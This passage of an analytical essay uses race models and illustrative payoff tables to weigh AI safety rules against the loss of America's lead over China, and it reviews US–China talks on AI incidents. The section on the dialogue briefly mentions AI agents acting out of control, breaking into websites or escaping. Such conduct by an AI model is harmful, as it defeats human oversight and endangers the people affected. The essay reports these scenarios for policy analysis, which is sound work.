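In this example the chance of disaster is 40 percent. With the same lead, it is zero if enmity is 0.3 or less, 60 percent at 0.75, and 70 percent at 1. More enmity raises the danger because the follower will take bigger risks to stop the leader from winning, and the leader must take bigger risks to deter it. A belief that the winner will gain a decisive advantage can make both teams less safe in this way if it raises *V* by more than *D*.

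The table shows how a rule requiring a safety level of at least 0.8 affects the model's results, with the lead still at 0.3 and enmity still at 0.5.

| Whom the rule binds | Who wins | Winner's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Leader | 0.6 | 40 percent |
| Only the leader | Follower | Just under 0.5 | 50 percent |
| Both teams | Leader | 1 | 0 percent |

If a rule binds only the leader, the rival wins and a disaster becomes more likely. If the same rule binds both, the follower can't cut its precautions far enough to threaten the leader, so the leader can take full precautions and still win. The one-sided rule does harm only because it requires more precaution than the leader would have taken anyway, so a minimum of 0.5 would change nothing. Much of Rule A (disclosure and testing) may also add nothing, since the largest developers already tested their models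 before any law required it.

### When knowing more makes the race more dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues compare this case with two others, one in which each team knows only its own skill and one in which no team knows even its own. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas and averaged over all possible levels of skill. The figures are for skill ranging from 0 to 1, so a team can make up for any lack of skill by dropping its precautions.

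| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0 percent | 56 percent | 42 percent |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50 percent | 67 percent | 67 percent |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60 percent | 72 percent | 67 percent |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80 percent | 83 percent | 83 percent |

Ignorance is safest because a team that knows nothing can't tell whether cutting safety would change the result. With two teams, giving up one point of safety raises a team's chance of winning by one point, but it also adds one point of danger in the half of cases it would have won anyway. If enmity is 0.5, the gain is no greater than the harm even at full safety, so neither team starts cutting. Once the teams know they are close, both have a reason to cut safety a little, because a small cut can decide the race.

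Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, find that learning about rivals' capabilities can increase the risk in a race, but can reduce it if it reveals that one side is far ahead. They also find that a race is usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly increases the chance of winning.

More competitors usually increase the danger, as the table shows. Armstrong and colleagues note an exception when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters much more than the speed gained by cutting corners. In that case, only unskilled teams take risks, and an unskilled team is less likely to win in a larger field. Danger also generally falls as skill matters more. If skill varies from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, the 42 percent in the first row becomes 23 percent.

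These results don't necessarily count against Rule A, even though it makes companies publish information. Rivals can already measure a released AI model's capability by using it, and the reports on internal AI models go to a state office. Rule A mainly adds information about precautions, which the model behind these results doesn't treat as uncertain in the same way. A company that learns its rival is more careful than it had feared may feel less pressure to cut corners.

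### Racing when winning is a bad bet

In the *Precipice* model, the winner always has something to gain. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a working paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), shows that companies may race even if they expect that reaching AGI would leave them worse off. In its model, each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises the company's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe but delays its arrival. When the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

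They find that when the number of companies passes a critical level, the expected value of reaching AGI turns from positive to negative for a company, but the companies race anyway. In a summary by her university, UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explains that a company that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country values a safe victory at 10 units, a safe victory by its rival at 0 and a catastrophe at −30, all compared with nobody building superintelligence. *V* is then 10 and *D* is 40, as before. Suppose also that each side has an even chance of winning if both race, and that the chance of catastrophe is the same whether one or both race. The table shows what each combination of choices is worth to the country.

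| Chance of catastrophe | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back, the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0 | 6 | 1.5 | −3 |
| 20 percent | 0 | 2 | −2 | −6 |
| 30 percent | 0 | −2 | −5.5 | −9 |

At 10 percent, racing is better whatever the rival does, and both sides expect to gain from the race. At 20 percent, racing is still better whatever the rival does, but both would be better off if neither raced. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to hold back gives little assurance because each side gains by breaking it. At 30 percent, racing is better only if the rival races, so reassurance that the rival will hold back can be enough to stop both.

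Two governments that agree AI is supremely important can still be in any of the three rows, or in different ones, depending on how dangerous they think it is. A government that puts the risk at 10 percent will race even if its rival has stopped.

Analysts disagree about which row of the table is realistic. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Aschenbrenner's 2024 remark that hopes for an international safety treaty seemed "fanciful" to him. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing have in mind and rejects it, partly because racing makes the opponent more likely to race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. In its model of the race between the United States and China, if ruin is equally likely whoever wins, a country gains no protection by waiting, so the shared danger slows neither side.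 This follows only if waiting can neither make AI safer nor persuade the rival to wait. In the last row, such a country would be choosing between −5.5 and −9, and it would race.

Even a country in the last row needs some confidence that its rival will hold back. If the rival's decision doesn't depend on the country's, the country should hold back only when the rival is at least 64 percent likely to do the same. This threshold falls as both sides believe AI to be more dangerous, and is 33 percent when the chance of catastrophe is 40 percent.

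### Which policies help

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that several policies can help in some conditions. Merging companies helps because fewer competitors put less pressure on each other to hurry, although it also concentrates power. A convincing commitment to go slowly can also help, because it gives competitors less reason to rush, so they slow down too. In the *Precipice* example, by contrast, the follower used the leader's caution to win.

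Giving each company more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on safety depends on how many companies are competing. More resources make AGI more dangerous above the critical number of companies and safer below it, where companies put enough of the extra resources into safety. A limit on computing power, one form of Rule C, could therefore reduce the danger when there are many competitors and increase it when there are only a few. It is unclear whether the real industry is above or below the critical number. Dziuda suggests combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain.

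A government project that puts safety before speed could also help by offering a safer route to AGI and prompting private companies to be more careful. UChicago Harris says Switzerland is working on something similar. Bueno de Mesquita adds that companies may want regulation for selfish reasons, since if a rule binds everyone, no company has to sacrifice safety to keep up.

### Whether rivals can agree to stop

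At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he was open to a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei said he would prefer such a pause, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start *Racing to Ruin* from this exchange and ask why such an agreement is hard to reach.

The model has two companies that advance at the same steady speed until they stop for good. A company's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Pushing the frontier carries a constant or growing risk of a disaster that ends both companies' profits forever. That risk disappears once both have stopped, and they go on earning from what they have already built. A company wants to continue as long as the yearly percentage growth in its profits is higher than the yearly chance of disaster. Because only percentages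 matter, multiplying all profits by a hundred doesn't change when the companies stop.

If each company immediately sees when the other stops and knows the other is rational, the race always ends. It goes at least as far as a monopolist would, and no further than the point where a company would stop if it assumed its rival would not advance. At that point, whichever company stops first can be sure the other will follow.

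Even when rivals agree to stop together, competition between them can make them stop much too late. In one example, the rate of disaster starts at 0.2 a year (reading the model's unit of time as a year) and grows by about half each year. If being ahead doesn't affect how the companies divide the market, both stop after one year, with a 22 percent chance of disaster by then. If a one-year lead would win 73 percent of the market, they stop after three and a half years, and the chance of disaster by then is 78 percent. These numbers are only illustrative.

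Fudenberg and Koh then drop the assumption that each company sees immediately when the other stops. If the news takes too long to arrive, a company that stops falls behind while the danger continues, and racing until disaster becomes one possible equilibrium. If the news arrives fast enough, the companies always stop, though each would prefer the other to stop first.

Distrust does more damage. Suppose each company fears its rival may be a type that never stops racing. In one example, each year of racing carries a 63 percent chance of disaster, and a company takes an average of two years to learn that its rival has stopped. The formulas give three results for this example.

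- If each company thinks its rival is less than 9 percent likely to be the rational type, both always race until disaster.
- Between 9 and 17 percent, they may stop together or race until disaster, depending on what each expects.
- Above 17 percent, two rational companies usually stop. At 50 percent, the chance that they race forever is at most 4 percent.

These thresholds are low because the danger is extreme. If the chance of disaster is 45 percent a year instead of 63 percent, companies that trust each other less than 38 percent always race. A rational government will also carry on after the other side stops if it sincerely believes AI is safe.

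Learning sooner whether a rival has stopped can make it harder for companies to stop together. If trust is about 8 percent, they can stop together when this news takes longer than about 28 months on average. When it takes between 7 and 28 months, they always race, because each prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Below 7 months, stopping becomes possible again, because a company that stops first can expect the other to respond quickly. Weak monitoring can therefore be worse than almost none, and an agreement on Rule C would need inspectors who could detect a violation within months.

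### What the models leave out

The figures above are not forecasts, because nobody has measured enmity or the rate of disaster for real developers. Some of the models' simplifications are also directly relevant to the race between the United States and China.

These models assume that the follower doesn't speed up by copying the leader. Armstrong and colleagues give each team a fixed level of skill, and Fudenberg and Koh have each company advance at its own speed whatever the other does. But if an American slowdown also slows Chinese companies because they have less to copy, the United States loses less ground by slowing down alone than the models imply. It also becomes harder to tell whether China has slowed down by choice or because it has fewer American AI models to learn from.

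In *Racing to Ruin*, a company that stops can never restart, and it learns nothing after stopping. In Gan's models, by contrast, most of a pause's value came from the safety research done during it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that if companies could restart, the race might go further because rivals could threaten to resume. The same threat could also make an early stop last, since each company would know that cheating would restart the race.

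If the danger continues after every company has stopped, for example because existing systems remain dangerous, companies weigh the gain from advancing only against the increase in danger. A high but steady danger no longer restrains them, since stopping wouldn't remove it. Making the technology uniformly more dangerous can prolong the race, because companies that already expect to lose everything have little left to protect.

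In both models, everyone also agrees on how dangerous AI is, and each side decides as a single person would. Real governments contain some people who favour speed and others who favour caution, and a rival's actions may affect which group wins the argument.

### What Washington and Beijing have said about slowing down

In September 2026 Amodei called for slower AI development, but said democracies should slow down only as far as they could without losing their lead over China. On September 13 Trump rejected the idea that the industry needed to slow down. He said the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way, according to *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. He called people who warn about AI "very negative forces" and said their scenarios would not happen.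 The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, wanted some safeguards but said losing the lead to China would threaten national security.

China's Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied to Amodei on September 14. He said fear-mongering and "vicious competition" would hamper global governance of AI, and called for open development that benefits everyone. Chen does not report Guo offering to slow down in return. Xin Qiang, an expert on the United States at Fudan University in Shanghai, said governance must not become a way to lock in one country's technological advantage. Ma Jihua, a technology analyst, said the United States would not hold back China's progress.

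Less than two weeks later, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general, so the dialogue isn't limited to systems that far exceed human ability. The Chinese State Council confirmed both plans in almost the same words but wrote "AI" instead of "super intelligence" (both texts are quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

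Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump then announced "joint guardrails" and told Fox News that both countries wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to the Epoch Times report *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026). He opposed any regulations that would destroy trillions of dollars of value, and repeated that "whoever wins SI wins". VOA reports that at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen he had also rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

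These statements are consistent if Trump thinks the race matters enormously and the danger is small. That would put him in the first row of the table of invented payoffs, where a country races whatever its rival does. Chinese officials stress cooperation and human control, but they have not said publicly that China would slow down if America did. So neither government has shown that it is in the last row, where reassurance would be enough.

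### What the dialogue covers

**Incident warnings.** Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the September summit that the United States and China had discussed AI agents acting out of control and cyberattacks by non-government groups, according to Arab48's *Washington and Beijing Open a Channel for "Superintelligence" Incidents* (2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, says it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to report.

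Experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* differed on the threshold for using the channel. Triolo thought an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would likely trigger it. Chan expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If the victim were in China, something like the Hugging Face breach might meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's.

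Triolo also pointed out that each government would first need its own system for making companies report serious incidents, since it can't pass on warnings it hasn't received. American state laws don't yet provide this reliably; SB 53, for example, didn't cover the breach. A better reporting duty under Rule A could therefore make the channel with China more useful without reducing the American lead much.

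Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, reports in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that Bessent said in a November speech he expected the US and China to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release. Shared tests could bring the two governments' estimates of the danger closer together. This may matter more than the warnings, because a side that thinks AI is safe has no reason to stop.

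Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that the two countries need to define clearly which decisions must stay with people, or commanders under pressure may simply follow a machine's recommendation. The agreement limits how armed forces use AI but not how fast either country develops it.

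Bessent said that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that America "must stay ahead". He also argued that keeping American laboratories at the frontier was the best defence against Chinese models used in cyberattacks. On November 16, three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

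Nothing announced so far limits computing power, automated AI research or the pace of development, or lets either country check whether the other has slowed down. Washington can learn through an incident channel that a Chinese system has escaped, but not that a rival has stopped, which is the information that matters in *Racing to Ruin*. Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, told a panel that the September results may be close to the most the two countries can achieve given their relations. He thinks China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up.

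### Whether restraint by one side helps caution on the other

Some supporters of safety rules argue that American restraint would strengthen people in China who favour caution, who could then say that the danger is real and that China would not be falling into a trap by slowing down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe a mechanism for this, in which a convincing commitment by one competitor leads others to slow down. *Against racing to AGI* similarly claims that racing provokes more racing.

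American politics gives some indirect support for the idea that one country's restraint could make restraint easier for its rival. Trump and Johnson both cite China as a reason not to slow down. If China visibly held back, that reason would be much weaker, and Americans who want stricter rules would find it easier to get them. The same could happen in Beijing, but its internal debates are much harder to observe.

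Amodei proposed slowing down while keeping the American lead, and China's Foreign Ministry treated this as confrontation, which suggests that the way restraint is presented matters. A slowdown combined with tighter chip controls may look like an attempt to keep China permanently behind, which is what Xin objects to. Chip controls make it safer for America to slow down because they lengthen its lead, but they may also make its restraint less convincing to Beijing.

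This is weak evidence against the claim, because Amodei had only made a proposal, and a company executive can't commit the United States to anything. It is also hard to infer from an official public reply what Chinese leaders would do if American developers actually slowed down.

The claim can affect the decision without being certain. Suppose China would definitely race if America did. When the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent, as in the last row of the payoff table, holding back is worthwhile for America if China is at least 39 percent likely to hold back too. In the second row, where the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent, that likelihood must be at least 67 percent, and China would also need some reason to keep its word, since it would gain by racing alone. At 10 percent, holding back isn't worthwhile however China responds.

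China's response hardly matters for Rule A, because a delay of one to seven days is acceptable even if China ignores it. The response matters much more for a one-sided version of Rule C, but the United States could test it without risking its whole lead. With a lead of about seven months, it could limit development for two months, invite China to match the limit, and resume if China refused. China would have to show within those two months that it had slowed down, and the two governments have not yet agreed on how it could do that.

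## Weighing the terms together

The estimates from the previous sections fit into one approximate test. A safety rule is worth having if

risk removed × loss from a catastrophe > (fall in the chance of being first × value of being first) + cost of waiting + fixed costs.

In symbols, *r* × *D* > *p* × *V* + *W* + *F*. The first section left out the cost of waiting, *W*, and the fixed costs, *F*. Rivals' responses change *p* and *r* rather than adding a term. *p* is smaller if China slows down when America does, and *r* is larger if Chinese developers also become more careful.

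### What cancels and what doesn't

In the first section's invented example, the rule prevents an expected loss of 0.4 units and adds one of 0.2 by helping the rival. If waiting adds another 0.05 units and fixed costs add 0.25, the rule adds 0.2 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.5 units in total. That is more than it prevents, so it fails. If AI matters ten times as much, the rule prevents 4 units and adds 2 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 2.75, so it passes. The rule starts to pass once AI matters about 1.7 times as much as first assumed.

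In general, multiplying every stake by *k* turns the test into

*k* × (*r* × *D* − *p* × *V* − *W*) > *F*.

A large enough *k* makes the rule pass if the bracket is positive, but no *k* does if the bracket is zero or negative. Believing that AI is more important, with nothing else changed, can therefore make a failing rule pass but can't make a passing rule fail. People who argue from competition draw the opposite conclusion from the same belief. Anyone who opposes a rule because AI is extremely important must also hold some belief that changes the bracket.

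Five such beliefs are common, and they don't all favour speed.

A lasting lead raises *V*. Leaving aside waiting and fixed costs, dividing the test by *D* shows that the rule must remove *p* × *V* ÷ *D* of risk. If someone comes to believe that a victory would be permanent, and *V* rises from a twentieth of *D* to half of *D*, every rule that shortens the lead has to remove ten times as much risk.

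If AI is harder to control, *r* is higher and being first is less valuable. Suppose a rule prevents one catastrophe in twenty. It lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points if that chance is 10 percent, and by 2.5 points if it is 50 percent. The winner also keeps control in only 50 percent of cases instead of 90, so falling behind loses less. Together, these changes make the rule's benefit about nine times as large relative to the loss from slowing down. But if the rule prevents only one catastrophe in a hundred among the more dangerous systems, it lowers the chance by just 0.5 points, the same as for the safer ones.

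A careless rival makes losing the race more dangerous. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if America wins and 20 percent if China does. For someone who thinks a Chinese victory is half as bad as a catastrophe, the harm of being overtaken rises from 0.45 of *D*, its value if both countries are equally careful, to 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5. For someone who thinks it only a twentieth as bad, the harm roughly triples, from 0.045 to 0.14. A rival's carelessness therefore matters most to people who otherwise care little who wins. If the American developers are the more careless ones, the same people should prefer that China overtake them.

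The benefits of greater wealth may level off, but a catastrophe would still take away everything. If extra income soon adds little to people's lives, as in two of Jones's three cases, believing that AI will make them a thousand times richer instead of ten gives them little more reason to hurry.

Finally, extinction is irreversible, whereas a government can repeal a rule that turns out to be unnecessary. This difference favours caution only if the losses from delay are temporary. They would be permanent if a rival gained a decisive advantage during the delay.

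### Why faster growth can justify slower adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, show how irreversibility can turn a reason for speed into a reason for caution. In their model, each sector of an economy uses an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be harmful, in which case the damage is proportional to how capable it has become, and some sectors that adopted it can't switch back. Society learns by waiting, because each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the technology is harmful. If people initially see a 20 percent chance that it is harmful, and harm would take 20 years on average to appear, 20 years without harm lower their estimate to about 8 percent.

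A sector should adopt the technology once this year's gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it. When the new technology is far more productive than the old, the old one's output hardly matters, and their condition comes down to

output > chance of disaster this year × chance of being stuck × (damage − output) ÷ (discount rate − growth rate).

The discount rate measures how much less people value output that comes a year later. Output and damage both rise with capability, so the technology's present capability cancels out, just as importance does in the test. The growth rate does not cancel out, because an irreversible loss keeps growing after the disaster.

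With a discount rate of 4 percent and growth of 2.6 percent, a permanent loss is worth 1 ÷ 0.014, or about 71 times its first year's value. With growth of 3.8 percent, it is worth 500 times its first year's value. If the chance of disaster this year is 1 percent and half of all sectors would be stuck, a sector can safely adopt the technology at the lower growth rate when a disaster would do damage of up to 3.8 times the sector's output. At the higher rate, the limit falls to 1.4 times. Faster growth also means that a short delay loses a smaller share of the technology's value, because more of that value lies in the distant future. In Acemoglu and Lensman's full example, the best policy takes about 40 years to bring the slower technology into every sector and almost 60 years to do the same with the faster one.

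The result depends on a disaster doing large damage. If the damage would be less than the output the technology adds, faster growth calls for faster adoption. Even when the damage would be large, faster growth can favour more adoption at first, because the new technology's advantage over the old one grows sooner. But Acemoglu and Lensman find that when society doesn't know how large the damage would be, any chance of severe damage justifies a longer wait.

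The model also leaves out rivals, so no one loses the lead by delaying. It covers how widely people use a technology, not how fast companies develop it, so the result is more relevant to Rule B (a six-month hold before public release) and to rules on users than to Rule C (a limit on computing power or automated research). It assumes that wider use neither causes the disaster nor teaches people how to avoid one. If early use in a few sectors taught society how to use AI safely, a faster start there could be better. Despite these limits, the result is a counterexample to the idea that a more powerful technology always justifies more haste.

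### The three rules compared

A worked comparison needs four assumptions.

- The American lead at the critical moment averages seven months. This matches Epoch AI's record, but the future lead could be very different.
- Possible leads follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a standard deviation of four months. About two-thirds of them then lie between three and 11 months. The spread is a guess.
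- A rival's victory is half as bad as a catastrophe. This is a value judgment, and a high figure for anyone who expects abundance to make the winner's identity less important.
- Waiting and fixed costs are zero.

If a rule shortens the lead by *x* months, the chance that America is still first is Φ((7 − *x*) ÷ 4), where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. With no rule, the chance is 96 percent. Losing three days, a tenth of a month, lowers it by about 0.2 percentage points. Since a rival's victory is half as bad as a catastrophe, the rule must lower the chance of catastrophe by half as much, or about 0.1 points, to be worth the delay.

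| Rule | Lead lost | Fall in the chance of being first | Risk it must remove | The same, if a rival's victory is a tenth as bad as a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A (disclosure and testing) | 3 days | 0.2 points | 0.1 points | 0.02 points |
| Rule A with slow compliance | 6 weeks | 4 points | 2 points | 0.4 points |
| Rule B, China slows down equally | None | None | None | None |
| Rule B, China avoids a third of the delay | 2 months | 7 points | 3.3 points | 0.7 points |
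| Rule B, China doesn't slow down | 6 months | 36 points | 18 points | 3.6 points |
| Rule C, half of computing power, drafting recovers half the gap | 1.6 months | 5 points | 2.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Rule C, half of computing power, drafting worth a fixed multiple of chips | 3.25 months | 13 points | 7 points | 1.3 points |

The earlier estimates of China's chance of catching up were higher for short delays because they treated every lead from 0 to 14 months as equally likely, whereas a bell curve makes very small leads less likely.

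Rule A has to remove 1 percent of the total danger if the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, and 2 percent if the chance is 5 percent. That is a low requirement, but a disclosure law that nobody acts on could still fail to meet it. If compliance delays development by six weeks, the rule must remove 20 to 40 percent of the total danger. A law that lets each company choose its own precautions seems unlikely to remove that much.

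If Rule C halves computing power on one side only and loses 3.25 months, it must remove about seven percentage points of catastrophe risk to be justified. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent can't justify it, because the total risk is smaller than that. For someone who puts the chance at 25 percent, the rule must prevent a little over a quarter of catastrophes.

Rule B has the widest range, from 0 to 18 points, because it is uncertain how much drafting a hold would prevent. The highest figure also requires the odd combination of China staying within seven months by drafting, but doing so through channels, such as theft, that a hold on public release doesn't block. If China did no drafting, the American lead would start at about 13 months, and a six-month hold would lose 4 points and need to remove 2. All these figures measure the lead in released models, not the lead inside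 the companies, which a hold may even lengthen.

The harm from waiting would add little to these requirements. Even if AI would end all deaths as soon as it arrived, and only people now alive count, a three-day delay would add about 0.006 percentage points, a 3.25-month delay about 0.2 and a six-month delay about 0.4.

The test also leaves out two corrections. Being first is worth something only if no catastrophe happens, so the rule needs to remove less risk when AI is more dangerous. But preventing a catastrophe sometimes only allows the rival to win, which makes prevention slightly less valuable. For the 3.25-month version of Rule C, the corrections nearly cancel if the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent. If the chance is 75 percent, as in the AI Futures Project's scenario, the required reduction drops from 7 points to about 1.8, because being first would be worth something only a quarter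 of the time.

If the average lead is only one month, with the same spread, America's chance of being first without any rule is 60 percent. A three-day delay lowers that chance by about 1 point, so Rule A must remove about 0.5 points, more than four times as much as before. If slow compliance causes a six-week delay, the chance falls by 14 points and the rule must remove 7. Each day of delay matters most when the two sides are level, and less when America is far ahead or far behind. Legislators who pass a light rule while the lead is long should review it if the lead shrinks.

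Strange Loop Canon weighs the same questions with a decision tree. In one branch, AI improves itself, the race with China is close and every month matters, so a rule that meaningfully slows America down is a disaster, while one that adds a small overhead doesn't matter. The answer does depend on the combination, but within that branch it depends entirely on what counts as "meaningfully". With a one-month lead, a three-day delay loses one point and a six-week delay loses 14, and a yes-or-no question can't show how much safety would justify either loss.

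### Spending money instead of time

Some protective measures cost money but don't reduce lead time, such as better locks on data centres or more safety researchers whom a company would not otherwise have hired. Jones (2025) asks how much a country should spend on protection if AI will arrive anyway. For such measures, *p* and *W* in the test are zero, and the reduction in risk is weighed only against the money spent.

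American agencies value preventing a death at about $10 million. Avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is therefore worth about $100,000 a person, which is more than national income per person. Alexander estimates that a testing programme would cost OpenAI $25 million. By the same arithmetic, that is worth paying if the programme lowers each American's chance of dying by about one in 140 million. Fixed costs of this size matter very little if there is any real risk of everyone dying.

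Jones finds that the best share of income to spend, *s*, satisfies

*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is the worth of a person's remaining years divided by a year's consumption. This ratio is about 180 for an average American. With a risk of 1 percent and a cautious estimate of 0.01 for effectiveness, the right side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 1.8 percent.

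His full model gives higher figures. In its main case, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone over ten years, and unlimited spending could remove half of that risk. Spending a full year's national income would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of national income every year, which lowers the risk from 1 to 0.67 percent. The best share is 8.3 percent if the starting risk is 0.5 percent, and 23.2 percent if it is 2 percent. These figures leave out future generations. Counting one future generation the size of today's population raises the best share in the main case from 15.8 to 29.5 percent.

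These results depend on guesses about how well spending works. Jones therefore ran 10 million simulations with different values, and the best share averaged 8.1 percent. In a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it. In the main case, lowering the assumed starting risk from 1 percent to 0.1 percent makes the best share zero. But in about two-thirds of the simulations, the best share was at least 1 percent. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, puts 1 percent of American national income at more than $310 billion a year and quotes Jones as saying that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

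Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, agree that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes, without any special concern for the distant future. Safety rules should therefore sometimes be compared with spending rather than with doing nothing. If $10 billion spent on security would remove as much risk as a six-month hold, without losing any lead time, the country should buy the security first and then judge the hold by how much it would reduce the remaining risk. A rule can also raise the money. Jones, for example, suggests taxing AI chips to fund safety research.

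### When the importance of AI is uncertain

A legislator who doesn't know how important AI will be can act now, wait for better evidence, or pass a rule that takes effect only if a specified event happens. Suppose, using invented figures, that AI is either dangerous or ordinary. A heavy rule that is in force on time has a net benefit of 60 units if AI is dangerous and a net loss of 20 if it is ordinary. If the legislator waits, the law comes too late to help or harm. Preparing a rule with a trigger uses 1 unit. That rule takes effect in time in three-quarters of dangerous cases and by mistake in a tenth of ordinary ones.

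| Chance that AI is dangerous | Act now | Wait | Rule with a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | −16 | 0 | −0.7 |
| 20 percent | −4 | 0 | 6.4 |
| 60 percent | 28 | 0 | 25.2 |

Waiting is best if the chance of danger is below about 6 percent, and acting now is best if it is above about 52 percent. Between those figures, the trigger is best. But if the trigger takes effect in time in only a quarter of dangerous cases, acting now becomes best above 27 percent.

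In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) defend a version of the middle course. They assume that AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution could arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it, that its military uses will eventually require some government oversight, and that governments need years to build the ability to provide it. They conclude that governments should avoid heavy rules for now but prepare to regulate well. To prepare, governments would collect reports from developers, protect whistleblowers, test models, hire experts and help companies guard against theft. They could also pass "if-then" rules, which take effect only when a stated condition is met.

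They call this radical because they want governments to spend almost without limit on it. If AI may be the most important invention in history, they argue, even a slightly better outcome is worth the money, and only harm to innovation needs careful weighing. This applies the cancellation result, since fixed costs become negligible at high stakes but lost time does not. They also claim that a measure with a 95 percent chance of being useless would still repay its cost a thousand times over. That is true only if the measure actually reduces risk in the other 5 percent of cases. In a third of Jones's simulations the best amount to spend is zero, which shows that large stakes can't justify a measure that achieves almost nothing.

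Reporting can take little work. Under a rule that the Biden administration proposed and the government later abandoned, about five companies would each have emailed the Commerce Department every few months. Winter and Bullock admit that governments with more power to regulate may use it too soon. They answer that elected politicians should supervise the regulators, and they leave wider emergency powers out of their proposals because a government could use such powers to entrench itself. They also doubt that rules in democracies would lower the long-run risk if research continued in authoritarian countries, and they give this as another reason to prepare first.

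Triggers are difficult to write. California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. The final training run for its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million, so a trigger based on cost would have missed it. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update such definitions, which is quicker than passing a new law but gives unelected officials more control.

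A rule with a vague trigger can also do harm even if it never applies, because developers who can't tell when it will apply may hold back. Gans (2024), who studies how fast society should adopt AI when its harms are uncertain, cites a study by Galasso and Luo in which patenting of medical implants fell by 35 percent after a possible extension of legal liability.

Timing is harder still. In Gan's scenario, the monthly danger first passes a limit of about 5 percent just after month 13 of 18, so a law triggered at that limit would have less than five months to work. New York's RAISE Act takes effect more than a year after Governor Hochul first signed it. A legislature that starts drafting only once the danger is clear would probably be too late, and even a finished law needs inspectors who can measure the danger.

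A trigger also needs a rule for when to end the limit. If a limit lasts until AI is safe enough, its length depends on how productive safety research is. Gan's limit on monthly danger delays AI by 12 months if research is as productive as the scenario assumes, by 25 months if it is half as productive and by 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. A limit with a fixed end date controls the delay but leaves the remaining danger unknown. With a seven-month lead, a one-sided rule that could last 52 months is much riskier than its expected length suggests.

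### Common errors

Most bad arguments about safety and speed leave out a term of the test or change its meaning halfway through.

- Counting importance on one side only. The writer describes what a rival could do with superintelligence, or what an accident with it could do, but never both. Scaling up the missing side by the same amount usually removes the conclusion.
- Treating months as defeats. "A month's delay would hand China the future" gives no lead and no spread. With an average lead of seven months and a spread of four, a month costs less than 3 points of the chance of being first.
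- Using the total risk as the risk removed. A supporter cites a 10 percent chance of catastrophe in favour of a disclosure law but doesn't explain how disclosure would prevent any of it. The same speech would support any rule at all.
- Pricing a wait in dollars. An estimate gives only a percentage of training cost for a rule that makes developers wait for approval.
- Confusing a shared limit with a one-sided one. Opponents charge a treaty with the whole lead that a country would lose by stopping alone, or supporters credit a national law with the safety of a treaty. The argument talks about "a pause" without naming who pauses.
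- Counting the same disaster twice. Someone values a rival's victory as highly as extinction because the rival might lose control of its AI, then adds the rival's accidents to the risk of catastrophe as well. Asking how bad the victory would be if the rival kept control separates the two.
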